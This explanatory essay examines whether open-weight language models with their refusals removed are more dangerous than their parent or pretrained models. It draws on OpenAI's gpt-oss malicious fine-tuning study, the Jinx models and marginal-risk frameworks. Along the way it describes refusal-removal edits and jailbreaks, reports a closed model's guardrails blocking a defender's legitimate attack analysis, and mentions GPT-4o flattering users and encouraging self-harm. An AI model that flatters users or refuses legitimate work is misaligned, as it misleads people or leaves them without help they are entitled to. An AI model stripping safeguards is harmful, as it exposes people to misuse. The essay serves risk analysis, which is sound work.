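# Is a model with its refusals removed more dangerous than its base model?

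## Base models, refusals and edited models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to text. The companies that build these models train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help making explosives or planning a school shooting. Some companies also publish their models for anyone to download, and other people then release copies that no longer decline such requests, often labeled "uncensored". Those who release or defend these copies often argue that a copy is no more dangerous than its base model, because removing the refusals adds no knowledge. Whether they are right depends partly on what "base model" means.

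### Where a model gets its knowledge and its habits

A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. Training adjusts these strengths when the model makes mistakes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has about 117 billion weights, stored in a file of 60.8 gibibytes (about 65 gigabytes). Anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run the model.

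Pretraining is the first stage of training and takes the most computing. The developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. gpt-oss was trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and the larger model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage and has learned a great deal about the world, but it is awkward to use. It may answer a question, or it may continue with a list of further questions, because many web pages contain such lists.

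Instruction training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of requests with good replies, then reward replies that people or automatic checks rate well. OpenAI also taught the gpt-oss models to reason in steps and to use tools such as a web browser. Refusal training is part of the same later phase, which developers call post-training. OpenAI used it to teach the models to decline a wide range of content, including illicit advice, and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a refusal. Refusal training produces an imperfect tendency to refuse. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes harmful requests that still get through and users who complain that chatbots turn down innocent ones.

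Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that support this, and adds that developers find knowledge hard to remove once a model has learned it. A stronger version of the idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which format to use with people. The best-known evidence for it is a 2023 finding that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well.

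The hypothesis is vague about what counts as knowledge. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make it measurable. They ask how much a person who already has a model's weights $\theta$ would need to add in order to reach a performance level $\delta$ on a task $T$, and they take the answer to be the length of the shortest program that does it:

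$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program with access to the weights, and its score is its average result on the task. If a very short program is enough, the model already contained nearly everything the task needs. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the team searched for short programs and reported upper bounds. On school mathematics, translation and instruction following, pretrained models could reach strong scores, but their best scores typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. So the ability was there after pretraining, and post-training made it easier to reach. None of these tasks involved hazardous knowledge, so applying the result to virology, for example, is an inference, though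 a reasonable one.

Post-training does more than teach format. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces one of its effects to weights in the network's early layers. The change altered how the model draws on the text a question refers to when processing that question, and it changed the quality of the model's judgment. Bengio and colleagues also observe that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training. Training in reasoning and tool use therefore adds skill. Refusal training, by contrast, aims only to change how the model responds to certain requests, and it leaves most of the model's underlying knowledge intact.

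A developer who wants a model not to know something has to act earlier, on the pretraining text. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the weight of several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training had not involved the halving. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology, so the halving seems to have achieved little. Casper and colleagues point to other projects in which filtering did significantly reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. How well such measures work matters for any copy without refusals, because removing refusals can only expose what the model learned in pretraining and later training.

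### Two things that people call a base model

Bengio and colleagues use "base model" in one table for the product of pretraining, before any post-training. The same table defines releasing a model as making "the base model" accessible to others, although the models that companies release to the public have usually been through post-training. The second usage is common among people who share models. The *Hub documentation* for Hugging Face, the site where most of them do so, describes a "base_model" field in which an uploader names the model behind a fine-tuned or compressed copy, whatever training that model had. Wallace and colleagues write "base gpt-oss" for a model that already had its tool training.

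A *pretrained model* has learned only to predict text. A *parent model* is a released, safety-trained model that somebody copies, and an *edited model* is a copy with its weights changed so that it no longer refuses. These names are clearer than "base model", which usually means the parent model in arguments about edited models.

Suppose someone removes the refusals from gpt-oss and claims that the edited model is no more dangerous than its base model. If "base model" means the pretrained model, then neither model has a trained habit of refusing, though the pretrained one may ramble. The comparison then depends on which model is better at giving usable help. Training in instructions, reasoning and tools very probably made the edited model better at this, so on this reading the claim is doubtful.

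If "base model" means the parent model that was edited, the comparison is quite different. Wallace and colleagues gave the safety-trained gpt-oss the Gryphon Free Response test, a set of long-form questions on biological risk. It scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. A copy with the same knowledge that does answer would almost certainly score higher. The test doesn't measure actual harm, but it is enough to distinguish the two readings of "base model". The person who made the copy may be right that the edit added no knowledge, but the copy would still answer questions that its parent refused.

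"Base model" can mean either the pretrained model or the edited model's parent, which is the model whose refusals were removed. This ambiguity makes the claim that the edited model is no more dangerous than its base model sound stronger than it is. Neither the edited model nor the pretrained model refuses, and the edited model and its parent know roughly the same things. Someone who switches between the two meanings can claim both similarities, but no single pair of models has both.

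### What comes with a download

A model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, so anyone who downloads or copies the model gets that tendency along with everything else it has learned.

Most protections other than refusals are not part of the model, so they don't come with a copy of it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, web access and content processing. A company that runs such a system on its own computers can filter requests and replies, watch for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break its rules. "Guardrails" is a convenient word for these protections and refusals together.

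An *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, comes without most of those safeguards. OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems around the models, and it acknowledges that some of them will need to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products. Casper and colleagues think it is worth publishing a filter alongside the weights, but users can choose not to run it. There is also no intermediary to notice what users ask for.

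For a person running gpt-oss at home, refusals may be the only guardrail. Removing them from current open-weight models is easy and common. In May 2026, WXXI News counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face edited by a single popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

Closed models can also be tampered with in this way. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights, and Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of such attacks used these services. But the company still runs the model, so it can filter the altered version's outputs or shut it down.

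### Why nobody can recall an open release

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August, it released gpt-oss-120b as open weights, and by the time of the paper people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If a similar fault had been found in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to. OpenAI states in the model card that it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access after release.

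Bengio and colleagues regard removing a model from Hugging Face or GitHub as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. Someone determined will find a copy that another person saved or hosted elsewhere. This is also true of edited models, since they are open-weight too. Once a copy without refusals has spread, neither the person who made it nor the company that built the original model can get it back.

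This changes what a developer has to test before release. With a closed model, it makes some sense to test the version the company will serve and correct mistakes later. With open weights, other people will go on to make many modified versions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks that worst-case assessments of open-weight models cover what the model can do after *malicious fine-tuning*, in which testers train the model further to find the most harm an attacker could get out of it.

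### Three kinds of edit

"Uncensored" covers edits with very different results, and some remove refusals on only one subject. Perplexity, an AI search company, made *R1 1776* by further training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. It checked the result on more than 1,000 examples covering sensitive topics, using human annotators and other language models to judge whether the answers were evasive. We can infer little from such an edit about how the model responds to a request for help with a weapon, so that has to be tested separately. Yet Wallace and colleagues cite Perplexity alongside publishers of general-purpose uncensored models in their list of "uncensored" versions of open models.

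Other edits remove nearly all refusals. Wallace and colleagues made such a version of gpt-oss for internal testing and did not release it. It refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept the original model's performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Some other edits have more side effects. People who say that an edit adds no knowledge mostly have edits like this one in mind, and the claim is most plausible for them.

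It is much less plausible when somebody removes the refusals and also trains new skills. Wallace and colleagues did this too, to see how far a capable attacker could get. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They gave gpt-oss additional training in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking exercises. The model improved substantially on many of the biology tests. They attribute this partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater skill in biology, two effects that a before-and-after comparison with the parent model would not separate.

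Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for ordinary science or cybersecurity work may unintentionally raise its dangerous capabilities, because the skills overlap. This may happen when a hobbyist removes a model's refusals and also trains it to program better, even if the download page describes the copy only as "uncensored".

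## The argument that an edited model is no more dangerous than its base

Some people who make edited models defend them on grounds of freedom and say little about risk. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford argues that an AI running on his own computer should answer his questions. He adds that "the knowledge itself is not illegal" and that users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the US radio network NPR quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals. He compares AI models to a search engine and says criminals use them because they are tools.

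These are arguments about who should control a model and who should take the blame. They don't show that an edited model is as safe as its parent, and Hartford himself thinks it good that popular public chatbots resist dangerous questions. The claim about danger is a separate one, and it comes in four main versions:

- *No new knowledge.* The edited model knows only what its parent knows. A model's danger depends on its knowledge. So the edited model is no more dangerous than its parent.
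- *Safe parent.* Somebody competent judged the parent model safe. The edited model has the same capabilities. So the edited model is safe too.
- *Do it yourself.* Anyone who wants the refusals gone can remove them. A ready-made copy therefore gives nobody anything new. So publishing one adds no danger.
- *Never refused.* The pretrained model had no refusals. The edit only takes away something the developer added later. So the edited model is no more dangerous than the pretrained one.

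### What would have to be true

One premise of the no-new-knowledge argument is that the edit did not change the model's knowledge or skills. Testers can check this, and it may be nearly true for a careful edit. The argument's premise about danger is much harder to defend, and people who use the argument often leave that premise unstated.

The safe-parent argument depends on what the parent model's evaluators tested. Wallace and colleagues point out that the developers of some recent open-weight models estimated possible harms by reporting how often the models refused unsafe prompts. That evidence doesn't apply to a copy that doesn't refuse. On OpenAI's standard test of disallowed content, for example, gpt-oss-20b avoided unsafe output on 94.7% to 100% of prompts, depending on the category, but those scores measure the behavior that an edit removes.

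Supporting the argument requires testing the parent model with its refusals removed. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, but few developers seem to be as thorough. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They compared developers' practices with four evaluation approaches they propose for the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* adds that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and have no obligation to publish the results. When a parent model is judged safe, that may therefore mean only that its developer was satisfied with it while its refusals were still in place.

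The do-it-yourself argument is about publishing a copy, so it could be sound even if the copy were much more dangerous than its parent. It holds only if everyone who would use the ready-made copy would otherwise have edited the parent or found another copy. Security Boulevard's *What is an Uncensored Model and Why Do I Need It* (2025) defends such models on similar grounds, arguing that adversaries can already get them on the dark web, so security staff need them too. The condition is plausible for a determined attacker, because removing refusals takes few resources, but less plausible for someone who types a question in anger and gives up when the model declines.

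How dangerous an edited model is depends partly on how easy it is to use. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that lets customers query edited models through a web browser, without the skill to edit a model or a computer that can run one. According to the same report, the company has not yet put robust identity checks in place.

The do-it-yourself argument also doesn't account for the combined effect of many people relying on it. If ten people publish edited copies of a new model on the same day, each can truthfully say that theirs makes no difference because nine others exist. But together they have made a version without refusals available to people who would never have edited the model themselves.

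The never-refused argument holds only if the pretrained model is as useful as the edited one and people have had access to it. Neither is true of gpt-oss. OpenAI never published the pretrained versions, and an edited copy keeps the long reasoning that the models learned in post-training. gpt-oss-20b solved 42.1% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition at its low reasoning setting and 92.1% at its high setting. The gap suggests how much long reasoning helps on hard problems, though it isn't a direct comparison with the pretrained model.

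### The Jinx paper

Zhao and Dong (2025) explain their reasoning about risk in *Jinx*. In August 2025 they presented ten edited models: one made from DeepSeek-R1, eight from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, and one from gpt-oss-20b. These models refuse almost nothing and, according to the paper, lose only a little general ability. Large AI companies use models like these internally to look for weaknesses in their safety training, and Zhao and Dong wanted outside researchers to have them too.

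The Jinx paper's one-paragraph ethics section says previous work has indicated that current open-weight models are not capable enough to pose significant risks. It concludes that Jinx, because it is a variant of such models, "does not introduce substantial real-world risks" and is mainly a laboratory toy. This is a very pure form of the safe-parent argument. The previous work cited is the gpt-oss model card, which OpenAI had published earlier the same month.

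The card's main finding is narrower than the sentence that cites it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" capability in biology or hacking, even after malicious fine-tuning. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

This finding applies easily to gpt-oss-20b, the model that Zhao and Dong edited, because it is smaller and generally weaker than the one OpenAI tested. It applies less well to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. OpenAI tested versions of both in biology, using jailbreaks to get round their refusals, and found them roughly comparable to gpt-oss on many tests. But it didn't give them the extra training or web browsing that it gave its own model, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimated what these models could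 do at worst. In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with its own o3 model. So the model card provides some evidence about nine of Zhao and Dong's ten models in biology and none in hacking.

It gives them even less evidence about other kinds of harm. The High capability threshold concerns severe harm, and a model well below it can still be useful to a blackmailer. To show that their copies don't refuse, Zhao and Dong used 100 prompts on subjects such as harassment, fraud, disinformation and invasion of privacy. OpenAI's worst-case tests did not cover most of these subjects. On those, the model card mostly reports how well the unedited gpt-oss avoids giving unsafe answers.

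The argument also treats low added risk as low absolute risk. Besides asking whether gpt-oss-120b could reach High, OpenAI asked whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It concluded that it would not, because one or more existing open models scored near it on most of the tests. That could be true whether all of these models were harmless or all were dangerous. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could raise open models to High or beyond without any single release making a clear jump. The Jinx paper doesn't mention this distinction and cites OpenAI for the general statement that open-weight models pose no significant risk.

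Finally, the finding dates from August 2025, so an edited copy of a 2026 model needs its own evidence. Zhao and Dong do qualify the finding with the word "current", which was fair at the time, and the copies they released then won't change. But in the next paragraph they promise to keep extending Jinx as more advanced open-weight models appear, and they don't say that they would assess the risk again each time. OpenAI's researchers warned in the same month that even small open models might eventually reach High. By the following summer, the UK AI Security Institute had found open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

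In their ethics paragraph, Zhao and Dong write that because the models answer without refusing, nobody may deploy them in production or make them accessible to end users. Yet the two researchers put the models on a public website. Visitors to Hugging Face's *Jinx gpt oss 20b*, the download page for one of them, are asked to log in and accept an agreement that limits use to lawful research, learning, experimentation and development. The page describes the model as unsuitable for minors and public deployments. The agreement also forbids users to "remove, alter, or circumvent any safety mechanisms", which is odd because the model is promoted for having its safety mechanisms already removed. Under the agreement, a user's access can be revoked, but this has no effect on a file the user has already downloaded.

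None of this kept the models within laboratories. Hugging Face's list of Jinx models at one point showed about 57,200 downloads for the gpt-oss copy, and 14,200 more for a version in a format popular with people who run models at home. Repeated and automated downloads can inflate such counts, but alignment researchers are unlikely to account for most of them. The commercial hosting service Featherless lists another of the models as public on its page *Jinx-Qwen3-32B*, while describing it as intended for research.

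The ban may be consistent with the claim that Jinx poses no substantial risk if "substantial real-world risks" means catastrophes and the ban is meant to prevent smaller harms, such as a model coaching a teenager in self-harm. On that reading, the paper concedes that the edited model is more dangerous than its parent, because it treats the edited model as unfit for people who could safely have used the parent and gives the missing refusals as the reason. Other publishers issue similar warnings. FriendliAI, another hosting service, reproduces the description of a different edited gpt-oss-20b, and that description advises against using the model in any public-facing system without external filtering.

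### Where the argument is strongest

For severe harms and skilled attackers, the argument is stronger than the Jinx paper suggests. OpenAI did far more to gpt-oss-120b than remove its refusals. If that much training did not bring the larger model to OpenAI's High threshold in biology or hacking, merely removing refusals from the smaller gpt-oss-20b almost certainly won't. Someone who publishes an edited gpt-oss-20b can reasonably claim that it won't turn novices into bioterrorists, and can cite serious research in support.

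In some areas there were few refusals to remove. Wallace and colleagues found that the original gpt-oss never refused in their hacking tests, so training it not to refuse brought no meaningful benefit there. In biology only one of their four main tests met with substantial refusals, because most of the others ask about laboratory problems without mentioning a weapon. An attacker who knows enough to ask for help in innocent-looking pieces can probably get much of it from the parent. (These were exercises and test questions, though. A plain request to attack a named hospital might well have met with a refusal.)

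Refusals in an open-weight model also do little to stop determined people. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, who calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. If he is right, a ready-made edited copy doesn't do much for a capable attacker beyond saving a little time.

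Defenders can have good reasons to want fewer refusals, too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face investigated with the help of open-weight models, because guardrails on Anthropic's closed models treated its analysis of the attack as an attack. The co-founder of Abliteration.ai similarly says his service will let defenders move faster by imitating bad actors. Such benefits may justify releasing a model with fewer refusals, but they don't make it less dangerous.

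Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a prominent critic of powerful open-weight models, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, The Decoder reports. So both sides should be able to accept an edited model that couldn't help anyone do serious damage even if it answered everything. They disagree about how to tell which models are like that and how much the smaller harms matter.

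### Why knowledge isn't enough

To conclude that the edit added no danger because it added no knowledge, one has to assume that danger depends on knowledge alone. But if two chemists have the same knowledge, the one who talks strangers through making a nerve agent is much more dangerous to the public than the one who turns them away.

Companies that advise businesses on open-weight models also don't assume that an edited model is no more dangerous than its base. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, who say that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. They warn that further training, merging or compression can weaken a model's built-in protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. A business that looked only at task performance would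 miss the change.

A simple sum shows where knowledge comes in and what else matters. Divide the people who might seek harmful help from a model into groups, such as bored teenagers, small-time fraudsters and organized gangs. The harm to expect from the model is then roughly

$$R = \sum_{g} N_g \times a_g \times u_g \times H_g$$

For each group $g$, $N_g$ is the number of people who seek help, and $a_g is the chance that the model gives them a useful answer. $u_g$ is how much a useful answer raises their chance of success, compared with what they would otherwise have used, such as a web search. $H_g$ is the harm done when one of them succeeds. The sum doesn't include the good that a model does, and nobody can fill in all the numbers with confidence, but it still helps show which quantities are missing from an argument.

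The no-new-knowledge argument is about $u_g$. A model that knows more can usually help more, so an edit that adds no knowledge should leave $u_g$ about the same. But removing refusals directly changes $a_g$, and how much this matters depends on the group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask a plain question and give up if the model refuses, while ten skilled attackers know how to get round a refusal.

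| | Casual askers | Skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|
| People seeking help ($N$) | 10,000 | 10 |
| Chance of a useful answer from the parent ($a$) | 1% | 95% |
| Chance of a useful answer from the edited model ($a$) | 95% | 95% |
| Rise in chance of success ($u$) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harm per success, in arbitrary units ($H$) | 1 | 100 |
| Expected harm with the parent | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| Expected harm with the edited model | 9.5 | 9.5 |

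As its defenders say, the edit makes no difference to the skilled attackers. But total expected harm nearly doubles, from 9.6 to 19, even though the edit adds no knowledge to the model. If there were only 100 casual askers, the total would rise by about 1% and the defenders would be nearly right. How much the edit matters here depends on how many people a refusal would have stopped, which no test of the model's knowledge can measure.

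An edit can also change $N_g$, because a model labeled "uncensored" may attract people who wouldn't have bothered to ask an ordinary chatbot. NPR reports that when a user of a cybercrime forum wanted an AI model to help with scam calls, another user recommended a tool for removing refusals. This is an anecdote, and the first user was already looking for help, but it shows how people with bad intentions hear about such tools.

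Even $u_g$ can change while the model's knowledge stays the same. Someone attempting a difficult task needs help when something goes wrong, and they need to keep at it. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a research center supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that he worries less about the information in edited models than about how they encourage users. He described a bubbly persona that responds enthusiastically to the idea of building a bomb. If encouragement keeps someone from giving up, their chance of success rises even if the model gives them no new facts. A clumsy edit may instead lower that chance by making the model's answers worse.

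$H_g$ changes least, because a given fraud harms its victim equally whichever model was used. However, a model that refuses nothing may lead some people to try something worse than they had planned.

The four quantities are multiplied together, so the argument holds when any one of them is close to zero for both models. If a small model has no useful information about pathogens, then $u_g$ is close to zero for biological attacks, and it doesn't matter how readily the model answers. But the same model may still be able to write a threatening letter.

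## Choosing what to compare the edited model with

Researchers call the quantity $u_g$ in that sum *counterfactual uplift*. Nobody can estimate it without deciding what the person would otherwise have used, and people who argue about edited models often make that decision without mentioning it. The alternative they choose is the *comparator*. An edited model has at least six plausible ones:

| Comparator | What the comparison can show |
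|---|---|
| The parent with its refusals intact | What difference removing the refusals made |
| The parent as a skilled attacker could already alter it | What a ready-made copy gives people who could have made their own |
| The pretrained model | What post-training added in skill and ease of use |
| The best other open-weight model | Whether the copy beats what people can already download |
| Closed models | Whether the copy offers anything that a commercial service doesn't |
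| The internet without AI | How much AI helps at all |

The right comparison depends on whose behavior is in question. A teenager who types one angry question into an ordinary chatbot would otherwise have been refused, so the right comparison for him is the parent model with its refusals intact. For a criminal group with a good programmer, it is the parent model with whatever changes that programmer could already make. People would rarely have used the pretrained model instead, and it is mainly useful for finding out where a skill came from.

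The best open-weight rival to an edited model probably has refusals of its own, so a tester has to decide whether to leave them in. If they stay in, the edited model may seem more dangerous only because it is more willing to answer. If people can easily get the rival without its refusals, it is fairer to compare two models that both answer. The same choice arises with closed models, because ordinary customers get the model with its guardrails, while a skilled jailbreaker can get more help from it. Comparing the edited model with the internet alone has a different drawback, because it credits the model with all the help that AI gives, including help that any other chatbot would have given.

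### The idea of marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds beyond that of what is already available. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarizes a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others that encouraged people to consider the marginal risk of open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies." So the idea included two comparisons from early on, and they may give different answers.

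Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. It borrows from threat modeling in computer security and has six steps, which an assessor works through for one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that would exist without open models.
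3. Describe the defenses that would exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily new defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They used these steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six couldn't show an increase in risk by themselves, they said, but that didn't mean the studies were wrong. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

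They also worked through two cases and reached opposite verdicts. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had free tools, defenders could use the same tools, and nobody had shown that malicious users were succeeding with open models. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

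They judged the marginal risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent to be considerable, even though the existing risk was already high. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. Open image models still increased the harm, because users could tune them to depict a particular person, and once somebody had shared a tuned model, others could use it without expertise. This case counts against a common argument about edited models, because it suggests that a new tool can lead more people to do something harmful even when they could already do it.

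Kapoor and colleagues say their procedure can't be used on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody has thought of. It also allows other baselines, including hypothetical ones such as releasing the same model only through a company's servers. They warn against assuming that this would be safe, since people can get round the safeguards on closed models too.

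### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made this kind of comparison in their gpt-oss study, published on August 5, 2025. They wanted to know how gpt-oss compared with models people already had, and how far a determined attacker could improve it after release. They don't cite Kapoor's framework, but they use much the same idea, which they call differential harm and define as the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies.

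To answer the second question, they had to test the most dangerous altered copy they could make, since the refusals in the published copy wouldn't stop an attacker who can alter the model. Testing that copy also saves work, because if it adds little to what attackers already have, so does any weaker copy that other people might make, including one with only its refusals removed.

The imagined attacker is skilled, has millions of dollars for computing and can collect specialist data, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Someone who could wouldn't need to download it. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, using its own most effective internal methods. It tested biology and hacking but not AI self-improvement, the other severe risk it tracks, because gpt-oss was far below the High threshold for that risk.

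Besides the copy with only its refusals removed, the researchers made copies with extra training. For biology, the training material included public datasets, in-house datasets, and laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. Assembling some of this took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so the result is best read as an upper limit on what novices could get. For hacking, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal and a web browser, but they blocked the websites that published solutions.

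The researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 (the May 2025 version), Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese companies, as open-weight comparators in biology. They added Perplexity's Deep Research, apparently a version of DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing, to estimate how much a browser would help a rival model. The closed comparator was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

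OpenAI's four biology tests gave these results for the copy with extra training:

| Test | What it covers | Against the open-weight rivals | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 | Worse |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Too close to all three to separate | Worse |
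| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| TroubleshootingBench | Problems in 52 unpublished protocols that biologists had used themselves | Clearly better | Worse |

The trained copy beat the human experts on Gryphon Free Response, where the expert baseline was about 20%. It did worse than they did at debugging protocols, despite the data made for that purpose. Having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help.

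SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, collaborated on four further tests. The tests covered knowledge needed to work with dangerous pathogens, methods in molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, the worst-case copies did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. These results are slightly less reassuring than OpenAI's own, in which o3 usually did better than the copies. They also leave out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were released after the analysis was finished.

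The results for hacking were much weaker. Extra training raised the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks that required multi-step attacks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The trained model often ran out of time, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches. It skipped web browsing 74% of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

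OpenAI found no significant advance in biology but allowed that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new capability. In the 2025 abstract, Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release the model. In the abstract of the version for ICLR, a machine learning conference, they write that the results led them to believe the net new harm "is limited". They come closer to a verdict there than in the 2025 paper, where they say they don't aim to make a final determination of risk. OpenAI makes that determination through a wider process that also considers threat models and available safeguards.

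### How far the result stretches

A good result for the worst copy applies to a plain edited copy only in biology and hacking, and only for attackers no better equipped than the imagined attacker. We couldn't have concluded much about the plain copy from a bad result, because the extra training might have caused it.

OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same training as gpt-oss, so its comparison understates the worst they could do. The choice was still cautious for judging what gpt-oss added, because it should have made gpt-oss look stronger than its rivals. A rival that still matched gpt-oss was probably as capable.

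Using o3 without its refusals as the comparison is less cautious, because the public could not use that version. Wallace and colleagues call it an upper-bound proxy, meaning that real attackers would get at most this much help from o3, and perhaps much less. The less help they would get, the more the comparison understates what gpt-oss added for them. This is hardly a problem in hacking, where the researchers used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

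The study has other weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues list themselves. Some scores are uncertain by several percentage points, and most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. The extra training data was fairly small and contained no examples of unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also looked only at test scores, and they acknowledge that models with equal scores may differ in how easy they are to run or how often they make things up.

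Even with these gaps, the study is detailed enough to show how much the choice of comparator matters. In biology, a copy of gpt-oss-120b with only its refusals removed would have been plainly more dangerous in August 2025 than its parent, which refused the Gryphon questions, but no more dangerous than what the million-dollar attacker could make from the same weights. It would have scored roughly the same as other open-weight models on most tests, once a tester had bypassed their refusals, and higher than them on TroubleshootingBench. It would have scored somewhat lower than a version of o3 that answers everything, but it would have helped with any question that the ordinary o3 declines.

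Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the edited model with the pretrained gpt-oss, and the study didn't compare it with using the internet alone, which would have needed human volunteers. Someone defending the edited model could therefore quote the comparisons with other models, while a critic could quote the comparison with the model it was made from, and both would be accurate.

### Disagreements about the baseline

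Kapoor and colleagues compare the risk from open models as a class with a world that has none. OpenAI's study, by Wallace and colleagues, looks at how much risk one more model adds when DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen are already available. Each new model can add very little risk by OpenAI's measure while the total risk added by open models grows.

It is reasonable for someone deciding whether to publish one edited copy to ask OpenAI's question, because DeepSeek's models will still be available if that copy is withheld. But a government deciding how to treat open weights in general needs to answer Kapoor's question, and collecting developers' assessments of single releases won't answer it.

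There is also disagreement about how much marginal risk should count. OpenAI gave it more importance for gpt-oss than for earlier releases, arguing that a developer can do little after releasing a model's weights. That reasoning seems incomplete, because the total harm a model can do matters more when nobody can undo its release. Wallace and colleagues partly accept this, since they want developers of open models to consider absolute risk too.

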